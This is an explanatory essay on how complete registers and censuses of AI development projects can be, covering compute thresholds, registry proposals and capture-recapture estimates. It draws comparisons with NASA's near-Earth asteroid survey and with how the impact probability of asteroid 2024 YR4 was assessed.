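# Registers and Censuses of AI Development Projects: How Complete Can They Be?

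## What a register of AI projects has to count, and how omissions are estimated

A register of AI projects is a list that the listed parties fill in themselves, because the law requires it or because they have agreed to. A census is someone else's attempt to count every member of a population, whether or not they come forward. Governments keep registers of companies, drugs, pesticides and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. They had very little of the kind for large AI models when Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) complained in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that policymakers knew only what AI companies chose to disclose.

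A list's completeness, or coverage, is the share of the real population that it contains. Calculating it requires knowing the population's size, but people usually draw up a list because they don't know that size.

A register's completeness also depends on its rule for what must be registered. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals register, a company must register a substance if it makes or imports more than one tonne of it a year. A firm that makes two tonnes a year without registering is undeclared, while one that makes 900 kilograms of a hazardous substance falls outside the rule, so the register can be complete without it. Projects can be absent from an AI register for the same two reasons, and only the undeclared ones count against its completeness.

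### The unit of counting

AI development has no standard unit for counting. A register could list companies, projects, models, training runs (the long computations that produce a model), chips or data centres, and the count depends heavily on which it lists. For example, an invented company, Tarnfield, has two projects, a language model and a video generator. In one year it starts four large training runs. One fails halfway. Another produces a language model that Tarnfield turns into four products, for chat, coding, reasoning and medicine. A third produces the video generator, and the fourth produces a bigger language model that the company keeps for its own staff.

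| Unit | Tarnfield's count | What the count leaves out or blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | Everything about what the company builds |
| Projects | 2 | Where one project ends and the next begins |
| Training runs | 4 | Nothing, but outsiders will rarely hear of the failed run or the internal one |
| Released models | 5 | The internal model; four of the five share one training run |
| Data centres | 3 | Two are rented, and other customers use them too |
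| Chips | 50,000 | Which chips train models and which serve users |

Suppose a list omits Tarnfield's failed run and its internal one. The list still includes the company and all its released models, but only half of its training runs.

Lists of AI models need a rule for what counts as one entry. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, counts new training runs. It treats the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one entry because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI chose this unit because further-trained variants are numerous and hard to track, though it concedes that some of them matter in their own right. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes letting developers group similar models into a "family" with one main entry. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which consisted of eight models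 when it was published and has since grown to at least fifty.

### Training compute and thresholds

Laws and proposals mostly base the cut-off on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Nearly all of these are operations on decimal ("floating-point") numbers, so the unit is called FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. One Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations a second at full speed, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks, for example 4,100 chips running for thirteen weeks. In practice it takes more, because no cluster runs at full speed throughout.

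A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and was 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which has since been revoked. New York's law also has a compute threshold.

The case for this measure starts from scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. The measure is also practical. A developer can calculate it before training starts, from the planned design and the amount of data, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. Because compute costs money, a threshold also spares small firms. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million and 10^26 about $70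 million. They acknowledge that the relationships between compute and error, error and capability, and capability and risk are all loose. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

Proposals differ on which training compute should count toward a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run and ignore later fine-tuning, which as of 2024 usually added about 1% more compute and in one large case 14%. McKernon and colleagues would count all training compute. The choice affects only models near the threshold as long as fine-tuning stays small, but it will affect more models as developers use more compute for fine-tuning.

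Epoch AI tried to apply such a threshold as an outsider, in a census of models above 10^25 FLOP. Its researchers went through the recent releases of seven companies known to own enough hardware, then looked for high scorers from lesser-known laboratories on public leaderboards, and then for the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models, ten of them labelled "speculative". Another 22 were probably below the threshold, but the researchers could not rule them out.

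Many developers publish neither the size of a model nor the amount of its training data, so the researchers had to infer compute from test scores. For models whose compute was known, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. That error wrongly put the model above the European threshold. A census of models can therefore include too many as well as miss some. The best argument for requiring developers to file is that they know their own figures.

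### Two proposals for a register

Hadfield and colleagues wanted every country to set up a national register of large generative models, with a threshold slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Developers would confidentially file descriptions of a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities with a secure office inside an existing department, such as Commerce or Energy in the United States. The model itself would stay with the company. A developer who lied or disclosed too little would at least lose the registration, which would make it illegal for both the developer and its customers to deploy or use the model.

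The 2024 proposal, which Hadfield co-wrote, fills in the detail. A model would go on the register if it met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a piece of one, or the equivalent in other data);
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning adjustable numbers that are in use while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the training data come mainly from a dangerous field such as nuclear technology, biological sequences or cyber-attack, or if the model has proved able to make work in such a field easier.

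McKernon and colleagues set the thresholds to exclude every model deployed before 2024 and include the next generation. The filing would cover the developer's legal identity and contacts, how open the model is, its parameter count and compute (each to within 10%), the amount and type of data, an outline of the architecture, hardware, security, test results, and how the developer monitors the model after release. Developers would confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

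Enforcement would rely mostly on the businesses that build on AI models. They would have to check on a public search page that a model is registered, and would face a fine if they didn't. Developers who failed to file would pay a percentage of annual turnover or a daily sum. This approach is based on the rules that require banks to verify who their customers are.

The filing would be due before public release. McKernon and colleagues considered an earlier date, noting that American drug companies register before clinical trials begin and pesticide makers before manufacture. They decided against it because early figures would be unreliable and laboratories would have to file for many models that they never release. Those are real drawbacks, but filing only before release means that Tarnfield's internal model would never appear in the register. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*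 (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a related scheme that does cover current and upcoming training runs, including their compute, data and architecture. Developers would have a reason to report because only those who contribute would receive safety information from the others.

The customer check is similarly limited, because a project that sells nothing has no buyers to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues expected a register to help here by separating scrupulous developers from evasive ones, who would then merit closer attention from law enforcement. It might, but officials can notice that a firm is missing only if its name appears in another source, such as a census, a tip-off or a chip seller's accounts.

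### Burden, secrets and ageing thresholds

Developers have reason to resist a register, because filing takes time and may invite further regulation. McKernon and colleagues respond by proposing no licences or mandatory safety standards, and by asking mostly for information that the developer already has. Their family rule would also spare developers much of the filing. A new version would need a full filing only if it exceeded the strongest member of its family by about 20% in size, compute, data or some dangerous capability, or if enough time had passed. Otherwise the developer would submit only the version's name. This seems a reasonable compromise, though the number of full entries will understate the number of models in use.

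A more serious worry is that the register would hold sensitive information. Competitors and spies would be interested in who trains what, where and by which methods, and a criminal could use test results to choose a model to misuse. Both proposals therefore call for confidentiality, and the later one would give the public access only to the search page. This would make the register harder to test from outside. A researcher with her own list of models could look up each name and learn how far the two lists overlap. But the proposal leaves open whether she could also learn the register's total number of entries, which she would need to estimate how many models both lists miss.

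Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the compute threshold over time, because a given capability takes less compute every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of this reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. A model that once needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 after about two years at the threefold rate, or after about seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold, which is a reason to raise it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate that about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. They forecast, with 90% confidence, that by the end of 2028 there will be between 103 and 306 above the lower threshold and between 45 and 148 above the higher one. They also tried a moving threshold that includes any model within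 a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This gives a steadier median forecast of 14 to 16 models a year. But with a moving threshold, a model of a given strength, dangerous or not, falls out of scope once the frontier has moved far enough ahead.

Some critics think training compute is failing as a measure. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when answering, by reasoning at length or trying many times. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds the problem of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

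Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which only has to flag models for inspection and which regulators can and should revise. McKernon and colleagues largely agree, and would replace the numbers with capability tests once good ones exist. Ansari himself comes close to this view, since he thinks training thresholds are useful as a pre-screen but insufficient alone. The argument seems largely right for thresholds used as filters, but it is weaker for thresholds used for counting, because each revision changes the population being counted. A register that was 90% complete under the old threshold may be 60% complete under the new one, even if no developer has changed its behaviour.

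### Estimating what a list misses

The simplest way to estimate omissions is to compare the register with a known total. Epoch AI's main database, for example, includes only "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. In 2025 Epoch's researchers knew of at least 324 models that were likely trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and 156 of them were notable. The notable models therefore made up at most 48% of all models above that threshold. The true share could be lower, because neither figure includes models that nobody has revealed. The estimate is only as accurate as the total, and good totals exist mainly for things that are manufactured and sold, such as chips.

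Where no total exists, the overlap between two lists can stand in for one. Ecologists call this capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them, let them go, and later see how many of a second catch bear the mark. For AI projects, let N be the unknown total, n1 the length of the first list, n2 the length of the second, and m the number of projects on both. The first list contains the fraction n1/N of all projects. If the second list is a fair sample as far as the first is concerned, the same fraction of its entries should turn up on the first list. That fraction is m/n2. So:

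n1 / N = m / n2, and therefore N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose that one list has 40 projects, another has 30, and 24 are on both. The first list includes 80% of the projects on the second (24 of 30), so it should also include 80% of all projects. That makes the total N = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different projects, so they appear to be 92% complete, with four projects missing.

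There might also be 20 projects that neither list could have found, because they publish nothing, hire quietly and file no declarations. The lists would still have 40 and 30 entries and share 24, so the estimate would stay at 50. But the true total would be 70, so the combined list of 46 would cover 66% of projects and miss 24 instead of four. The usual formula for sampling error would still put the total at no more than about 55, because it accounts only for chance in which projects each list includes.

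The hidden projects break two of the estimate's assumptions. The first is that, for at least one of the two lists, every project has the same chance of being included. Here 20 projects have no chance of appearing on either. The second is that the lists are independent, meaning that a project's presence on one doesn't make its presence on the other more likely. This may well hold among the 50 findable projects, but it can't hold among all 70, because whatever keeps a hidden project off one list also keeps it off the other. If the lists were independent across all 70 projects, the expected overlap would be 40 × 30 / 70, or about 17, but the actual overlap is 24. A compiler who doesn't know the true total will take the high overlap as a sign that the lists miss few projects.

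The estimate also assumes that the population doesn't change between the first list and the second, which is hard to satisfy in a field where new models appear every month, and that the compilers match entries correctly. If four of the 24 shared projects go unmatched because they have different names on the two lists, m drops to 20 and the estimate rises to 60. Matching also depends on the choice of unit, because a register of model families and a census of training runs have to be converted to a common unit before anyone can count the overlap.

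For AI, the most worrying assumption is that the lists are independent. A company with investors, customers and a legal department will probably both declare its models and announce them publicly, so a register and a public census will tend to contain the same firms. The result is best read as an estimate of how many projects could be found, which makes it a lower bound on the total. A third list helps to detect this kind of dependence among findable projects, but it does not help to count projects that have no chance of appearing on any of the three.

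The remaining method is to model how likely a search is to find a project. Suppose an analyst searches electricity records for large unregistered data centres and finds 12. If she has reason to think such a search finds 60% of sites of that size within a year, she can estimate that there are about 20 in total. If the true detection probability is 30%, there are about 40. She can't work out the detection probability from the 12 finds alone, so she has to estimate it separately, for instance through a trial in which a colleague plants records of known sites and counts how many she identifies.

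This approach lets her treat hidden projects as a separate class with a lower probability of being found, which the overlap formula can't do. Searching for several years also helps, as long as each year's chance of finding a site is independent of the others. At 30% a year, the chance of finding a given site within three years is then 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But if the first search misses a site because it has its own generators, the third will miss it for the same reason.

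## The near-Earth asteroid survey and its 90 percent target

A near-Earth asteroid is an asteroid whose orbit brings it within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Some of these orbits cross the Earth's, and occasionally an asteroid hits. The US Congress has twice asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids above a certain size. To know how close it is to 90%, NASA has to estimate how many it hasn't found. The list is a census, since astronomers have to find every asteroid on it themselves, and they have spent decades working out how much it misses.

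### The targets and the tally

The first target was for asteroids larger than 1 km, which could cause a global catastrophe. NASA adopted it in 1998 with a ten-year deadline and reached it by 2011. Congress set the second target in the NASA Authorization Act of 2005, which required the agency to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 m across by the end of 2020. An object of that size could devastate a region. Congress provided no money specifically for the search, and for years NASA turned down proposals for a space telescope designed for it. Less than half of the objects had been found by the deadline.

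The counts in this table come from NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), and the last column follows from them by arithmetic.

| Size class | Target | Deadline | Known | Estimated still to find | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than 1 km | 90% | 2008 | 874 | 50 | about 95% |
| Larger than 140 m | 90% | end of 2020 | 11,373 | 14,000 | about 45% |

Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave rounder numbers in February 2026. She said there were roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 m and that about 40% had been located (The Washington Times, 2026). By either estimate, astronomers would have to roughly double the number they have found to reach 90%.

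The percentage also depends on the size range counted. The European Space Agency's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* estimates that only about 30% of asteroids between 100 and 300 m have been found, a range that excludes larger asteroids, which are easier to find.

### Counting re-detections

Astronomers can estimate how complete the catalogue is by capture-recapture, using the catalogue as the first list and a year's detections as the second. If a telescope that isn't aimed at known objects detects 100 asteroids of a certain size, and 96 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 96% complete for that size.

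Alan Harris and Paul Chodas, two American astronomers, have used re-detections in this way for years. They estimate that the catalogue contains about 96% of asteroids in the 1 km class. The method works best for sizes where both new discoveries and re-detections are plentiful, roughly from 1.4 km down to 60 m. Smaller asteroids are detectable only when they pass close to the Earth, and few are detected a second time, so Harris and Chodas had to extrapolate for the smallest sizes.

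Even for large asteroids, the two lists are not quite independent. Some orbits bring an asteroid into easy view every few years, while others keep it faint or low in the sky. Both lists therefore tend to include the same easily seen asteroids, and a plain re-detection count overstates how complete the survey is.

### Simulating the survey

To correct for this, astronomers work out how likely a telescope was to detect an asteroid of each brightness on each kind of orbit. *NEOMOD 2* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2023) does this for the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, using about 224,000 sets of images that the survey's main telescope took between 2013 and 2022.

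For each set of images, the researchers calculated which asteroids with known orbits had been in the field of view, then checked which of them the survey's software had detected. The software must find an asteroid in at least three images of a set, which usually has four. This gave them the fraction of asteroids detected at each level of brightness on each night. They discarded nights with fewer than 250 known asteroids in view, because the fractions would have been unreliable, and made a separate correction for fast-moving objects, which leave faint streaks instead of points.

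Next they invented asteroids. They divided the possible orbits into thousands of bins, put 10,000 imaginary asteroids into each, and calculated when each one would have crossed the telescope's field of view. An asteroid that crosses it several times has several chances of detection. If the chances are 50%, 50% and 20%, the probability that the survey finds it at least once is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8

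Averaging over all the imaginary asteroids in a bin gives the detection probability for that kind of orbit. If that probability is 80% and the survey found 40 real asteroids in the bin, there should be about 50 real ones in total.

Many bins have too few real asteroids for this division to mean much. Nesvorný and colleagues therefore also modeled how asteroids reach near-Earth orbits. Most come from the main asteroid belt, between Mars and Jupiter, where the planets' gravity gradually moves them onto new orbits. The team simulated 100,000 bodies leaving each of eleven regions of the belt, and added comets as a twelfth source. They then adjusted the contribution of each source, and the number of asteroids at each brightness, until the model's predictions matched the survey's actual detections. The fitted model also covers orbits on which the telescope found few or no asteroids.

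For the 1 km class, the estimate was 936 ± 29 asteroids. The October 2022 catalogue had 854 of them, or 91 ± 4%. That is only slightly lower than the 96% from re-detections, but it implies about 82 missing asteroids rather than 36. Nesvorný and colleagues concede that the re-detection figure may be better for this class because there are so many re-detections to count.

The simulation can, however, reveal kinds of asteroids the survey misses entirely, which re-detections can't. When the team ran imaginary large asteroids through 28 telescope-years of Catalina observations, about 4% never appeared in any image. Most of these either have orbits close to the Earth's in size, which can keep them out of view for years, or are best seen from the southern hemisphere. The simulation can identify them because the survey recorded where its telescopes pointed. Two telescopes in Chile and South Africa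 have since begun to cover the southern sky, and the Chilean one has already discovered an asteroid in the 1 km class.

Outsiders can check such estimates too. *The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) presents an independent population model that takes the detection rates of nine surveys over 10,033 nights entirely from public data.

### From brightness to size

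Congress defined its targets by diameter, but an ordinary telescope measures only brightness, and a small, pale asteroid can look as bright as a large, dark one. Astronomers convert between the two with the formula

D = 1329 km × 10^(−H/5) / √p

where D is the diameter and p is the albedo, roughly the share of sunlight that the surface reflects. H is the absolute magnitude, the brightness the asteroid would have at a standard distance, on a scale where lower numbers are brighter.

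Astronomers usually assume an albedo of 0.14, which gives an asteroid with H = 22 a diameter of 141 m. Surveys therefore often treat H = 22 as the limit of the 140 m class. The same asteroid would be 237 m across with an albedo of 0.05 and 106 m across with an albedo of 0.25. A 140 m asteroid with an albedo of 0.03 has H = 23.7, so a count that stops at H = 22 leaves it out.

Infrared telescopes help because they detect an asteroid's heat, and dark surfaces are slightly warmer than pale ones. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, combined the brightness counts from their earlier model with the albedos of 428 asteroids that NASA's infrared satellite WISE had measured in 2010. They found a dark group with a typical albedo of 0.03 and a pale group with a typical albedo of about 0.17. Smaller asteroids were paler on average. The team estimated that 20,000 ± 2,000 near-Earth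 asteroids are larger than 140 m and 830 ± 60 are larger than 1 km.

A modest error in albedo noticeably changes these totals. Suppose astronomers assume an average albedo of 0.14 when the true average is 0.18. The real diameters are then √(0.14/0.18), or about 0.88, times the estimated ones. In the model, the number of asteroids larger than D is roughly proportional to D^(−1.5) near 140 m. The number above 140 m is therefore multiplied by 0.88^1.5, or about 0.83, which reduces an estimate of 25,000 to about 20,700.

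Nesvorný and colleagues ran their own model with three different assumptions about albedo:

| Assumed albedos | Larger than 1 km | Larger than 140 m | Share known if 11,373 are catalogued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix at every size | 779 | 20,000 | 57% |
| Mix measured for asteroids of 1–3 km, used for all | 891 | 22,100 | 51% |
| Mix that varies with size | 828 | 18,000 | 63% |

The last column is a simplification because it divides NASA's August 2025 count by each total. Most catalogued asteroids have no measured diameter either, so a change in the assumed albedo also changes how many known objects belong in the class. For example, NASA counts 874 known asteroids above 1 km, but the 2024 model's total, known and unknown, is only 830, which gives a completeness of 105%. The two counts probably put the 1 km line at different brightnesses.

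Astronomers also revise their measurements of brightness. The catalogue had 898 asteroids in the 1 km class in August 2020, 854 in October 2022 and 805 in March 2023. The count fell because astronomers had remeasured the brightness of many asteroids and found that nearly a hundred were too faint for the class.

### Why population estimates disagree

In 2011 Amy Mainzer and colleagues, who ran the WISE asteroid search, estimated that there were 981 ± 19 near-Earth asteroids above 1 km and 20,500 ± 3,000 above 100 m. The 2024 model has about 15% fewer above 1 km and about 50% more above 100 m (30,000). Both teams used the WISE albedos, so the data can't explain all of the difference.

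Nesvorný and colleagues blame the way the earlier team combined albedo with brightness. WISE shows the mix of dark and pale asteroids at a given size, but the conversion requires the mix at a given brightness, which includes far fewer dark asteroids. A dark asteroid has to be much larger than a pale one to look equally bright, and large asteroids are rarer. In their example, dark asteroids make up a quarter of the asteroids at any given size but only 2.5% at any given brightness. Using one mix in place of the other can change the size estimates by a factor of about two. The criticism seems convincing because it concerns a step in the calculation that anyone can check.

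Two figures for late 2022 differ because one uses a brightness limit and the other a size limit. The 2023 model implies that astronomers knew 47–49% of asteroids brighter than H = 22. (The 2024 paper gives 35% for the same class and cites the 2023 paper for it, so one of the figures is probably a mistake.) *The NEO Surveyor Near Earth Asteroid Known Object Model* (2023), which simulates the main surveys to date, estimates that only about 38% of asteroids larger than 140 m were known. *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* (2023) notes that many asteroids larger than 140 m are so dark that they are fainter than H = 22, and that these are the hardest to find.

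The estimates diverge most for small objects. At a brightness corresponding to a diameter of about 10 m, Harris and Chodas estimate 24 million asteroids, while the 2023 model gives nine million. Harris and Chodas extrapolated from larger sizes, partly to match the rate at which satellites and other sensors record explosions in the atmosphere. Nesvorný and colleagues object that small asteroids have different orbits from large ones and are each more likely to hit the Earth, so the rate of explosions can be high even if there are fewer asteroids.

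But their own model doesn't match the explosions well. The records suggest that an object larger than 10 m arrives about once every ten years, while the 2024 model gives an interval of about 40 years. The team acknowledges the problem and suspects that it assumed small asteroids were paler than they are, and so underestimated their sizes, because WISE measured hardly any below 100 m. Asteroids that hit the atmosphere can be counted without telescopes, so they provide a useful check on the telescope-based estimate, which in this case is probably wrong.

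### Numbers found and risk removed

A catalogue can be 45% complete by number and have removed far more than 45% of the risk. For example, suppose there are 100 undiscovered asteroids, all equally likely to hit the Earth. One would kill a billion people and the other 99 would kill 100,000 each. Finding the big one makes the catalogue 1% complete but accounts for 99% of the expected deaths. Once an asteroid is discovered, astronomers can calculate its path, and they find that nearly every asteroid will miss. If one is on course to hit, people have time to deflect it or get out of the way.

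Real asteroids differ less neatly, but most are small. In the first row of the table above, about 7,300 of the 20,000 asteroids larger than 140 m are larger than 300 m. The other 63% are between 140 and 300 m, so the completeness of the class depends mostly on how many of its least dangerous members have been found. The usual figure is the share found of all asteroids above a given size, which *Survey Simulations of a New Near-Earth Asteroid Detection System* (2015) calls integral completeness. A planner could learn more about where the remaining danger lies from differential completeness, the share found within a narrow band of sizes.

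Impacts by the largest asteroids are also much rarer. The 2024 model estimates that asteroids larger than 1 km hit about once every 640,000 years on average, and those larger than 140 m about once every 20,000 years. According to NASA's summary, a NASA study team judged that completing the 90% survey at 140 m would remove 99% of the risk to people from undetected asteroids. That figure is less certain than the completeness percentage because it depends on assumptions about casualties as well as on the count.

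An asteroid's orbit also affects how likely a survey is to find it, because many near-Earth asteroids never come near the Earth. *Surveying the Inner Solar System with an Infrared Space Telescope* (2016) describes a simulation of Sentinel, a private space telescope that never flew. In the simulation, Sentinel found a considerably higher share of the asteroids that would hit the Earth than of near-Earth asteroids in general. An asteroid on a collision course has to cross the Earth's orbit, which tends to bring it into view.

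### The blind spot toward the Sun

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 m across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the energy of 400–500 kilotons of TNT. The blast injured more than a thousand people, mostly through broken glass. Nobody detected the asteroid beforehand because it approached from the direction of the Sun. Ground-based telescopes can't search that part of the sky in daylight, and when an asteroid is between the Earth and the Sun, its unlit side faces us.

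The Chelyabinsk asteroid would have been a surprise even if NASA had met both targets, because it was much smaller than 140 m. According to the 2024 model, there are between 307,000 and 427,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 30 m and about 6.5 million larger than 10 m, almost all of them undiscovered.

The blind spot also affects large asteroids, though less severely. Astronomers can detect most of them on an earlier pass, when they are on the night side of the Earth, and then predict their return from any direction. This is harder for the Atens, asteroids that spend most of their time inside the Earth's orbit. *Space-Based Infrared Near-Earth Asteroid Survey Simulation* reports that an idealised ground-based survey, with no losses to moonlight or blurred images, would find only 66% of Atens larger than 1 km in ten years.

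Two new telescopes should raise the totals. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile released its first images in June 2025 and is designed to scan the southern sky for ten years. Vereš and Chesley (*High-fidelity Simulations of the Near-Earth Object Search Performance*, 2017) forecast that Rubin alone would find 55 ± 5% of near-Earth objects brighter than H = 22. With existing discoveries and other surveys, the total would reach about 77%, short of the 90% target.

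Forecasts like this depend on the schedule. *The Large Synoptic Survey Telescope as a Near-Earth Object Discovery Machine* (2017) assumed that Rubin's survey would start in 2022, by which time other telescopes would have found 54% of the potentially hazardous asteroids brighter than H = 22. Rubin started years later. The 2023 model's figure for 2022 is lower, at 47–49%, but it covers all near-Earth asteroids, including those that can't come close to the Earth, so it can't be compared directly with the forecast.

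NEO Surveyor, the space telescope that NASA had long declined to fund, now has a planned launch date of September 2027. It will observe from about 1.5 million km from the Earth, in the direction of the Sun, and can look within 45 degrees of the Sun. Because it detects heat, it should find dark asteroids about as easily as pale ones, and its measurements will give diameters without an assumed albedo. NASA requires it to find two thirds of the asteroids larger than 140 m in its first five years, and *The Near-Earth Object Surveyor Mission* gives a planned completeness of 82% by then. NASA expects the 90% target to take up to ten years of observations. If the telescope launches on schedule, it would reach the target around 2037, some 17 years after the deadline.

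### Why the method works for asteroids

Completeness estimates for asteroids differ by ten or twenty percentage points in the 140 m class and by less above 1 km. That is good agreement for a population nobody can count directly, and it is due in large part to how asteroids behave.

An asteroid follows a predictable orbit. Once astronomers have measured that orbit, they can calculate where the asteroid was on any night in the past decade and check whether the survey's software should have found it. Nesvorný and colleagues measured their detection rates this way. Knowing the orbit also lets astronomers recognise the same asteroid years later without relying on a name. The compiler of a list of AI projects has neither advantage, since a project can move to another country or reappear as a new company.

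A survey that misses an asteroid because of cloud or moonlight will also usually get another chance within a few years, when the asteroid returns to view. The population hardly changes in the meantime, because asteroids typically stay on near-Earth orbits for millions of years, whereas new AI models appear every month.

Most importantly, asteroids don't respond to being searched for. An undiscovered asteroid with the same orbit and brightness as a known one is equally easy to find, so astronomers can apply detection rates measured on known asteroids to unknown ones. Doing the same with AI projects is much riskier. If an inspector detects 90% of declared data centres from their electricity use, a developer who wants to stay hidden can learn of this and split its chips between several smaller sites. The 90% rate will then no longer apply to the projects the inspector most wants to find.

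## Asteroid 2024 YR4 and how published impact probabilities are judged

Once an asteroid is in the catalogue, astronomers can estimate its chance of hitting the Earth, and space agencies publish the result. The estimate covers only that asteroid, not undiscovered ones. Outsiders can't easily judge it by the outcome, because nearly every listed asteroid misses, whether the estimate was good or bad. They can check it in other ways, and astronomers used most of these on 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 m across. Its published chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 was briefly about 3%.

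### From discovery to dismissal

The NASA-funded survey ATLAS discovered YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid had passed the Earth at 2.2 times the distance of the Moon. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia measured its position within twelve hours, and that the Catalina Sky Survey found it in its own images from the day before the discovery. These observations were enough for all three impact-monitoring centres, at NASA, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the Italy-based service NEODyS, to flag a possible collision in 2032.

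The values below come mainly from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The January entries come from *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a presentation by an orbit specialist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and from the *Final Notification* (2025) of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and modellers.

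| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 January 2025 | about 0.5% | Almost daily measurements since discovery |
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimate passed 1%, IAWN's threshold for a warning |
| Early February | 2.3% | Telescopes of about 2 m had taken over as the asteroid faded |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Observations resumed after the full moon |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New data overnight, including some from the Very Large Telescope in Chile |
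| 20 February | 0.28% | Another night of observations |
| 23 February | 0.004% | More data from the largest telescopes on the ground |

The full moon had stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February. When the sky darkened again, YR4 was so faint that only large telescopes could measure it usefully. IAWN helped their observers avoid duplicating work while keeping enough overlap for observatories to check one another. *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action* (Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues, 2025) reports that on 8 March the three centres formally excluded an impact in 2032. Two weeks later the asteroid became too faint for ground-based telescopes, which will not see it again until 2028. If the large telescopes had been unavailable in late February, the 3% estimate might have stood for three years.

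Only one earlier asteroid had caused comparable concern. In December 2004, the estimated probability that Apophis, which is about 375 m across, would hit Earth in 2029 reached almost 3%. That alert lasted a few days because astronomers found Apophis in archived images taken three months before its discovery, and the longer record of its motion ruled out the impact. The earliest images of YR4 they could find at the time were taken only two days before its discovery, so they had to wait for new ones.

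### Why the probability rose first

Astronomers fit an asteroid's orbit to measured positions, each of which has some error, so many slightly different orbits fit about equally well. NASA's current software, Sentry-II, picks thousands of random points throughout the range of possible orbits and looks for those that lead to an impact, according to *NASA’s Next-Generation Asteroid Impact Monitoring System Goes Online*. The impact probability is roughly the share of possible orbits that hit the Earth. Years ahead, the asteroid's possible positions usually form a long, thin line, because a small error in its orbital period adds up over time.

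The probability can rise even if the asteroid doesn't change course. Suppose the line is 1,000,000 km long, every point on it is equally likely, and the Earth covers 13,000 km of it. The chance of an impact is 13,000 / 1,000,000, or 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 13,000 / 420,000, or 3.1%. If further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

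A rise from 1.3% to 3.1% does not make another rise likely. When the line was 1,000,000 km long, there was about a 42% chance that the shorter line would include the Earth, which would raise the estimate to 3.1%, and a 58% chance that it wouldn't, which would lower the estimate to 0%. The average is 0.42 × 3.1% + 0.58 × 0%, or 1.3%, the same as the earlier estimate. If estimates rose on average, astronomers would be making a mistake, because they could predict the rise and should have included it from the start.

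Astronomers can also forecast how an estimate will change. On 4 February 2025, while the impact probability for YR4 was still rising, Farnocchia presented simulations of how future observations might affect it. It would most likely drop below 0.1%. In the worst case it would exceed 20% before the asteroid faded from view in April, and there was some chance that it would remain significant for years. Two weeks later the probability fell steeply, as he had publicly said was likely.

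### The Moon

The range of possible positions shrank and moved away from the Earth, but it still included the Moon. NASA's estimate of the chance of a lunar impact on the same date rose from 0.8% to 1.7% in the second half of February 2025. NASA raised it to 4.3% after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid that spring. A lunar impact would not have threatened people on Earth, but it could have affected satellites and any astronauts on or near the Moon.

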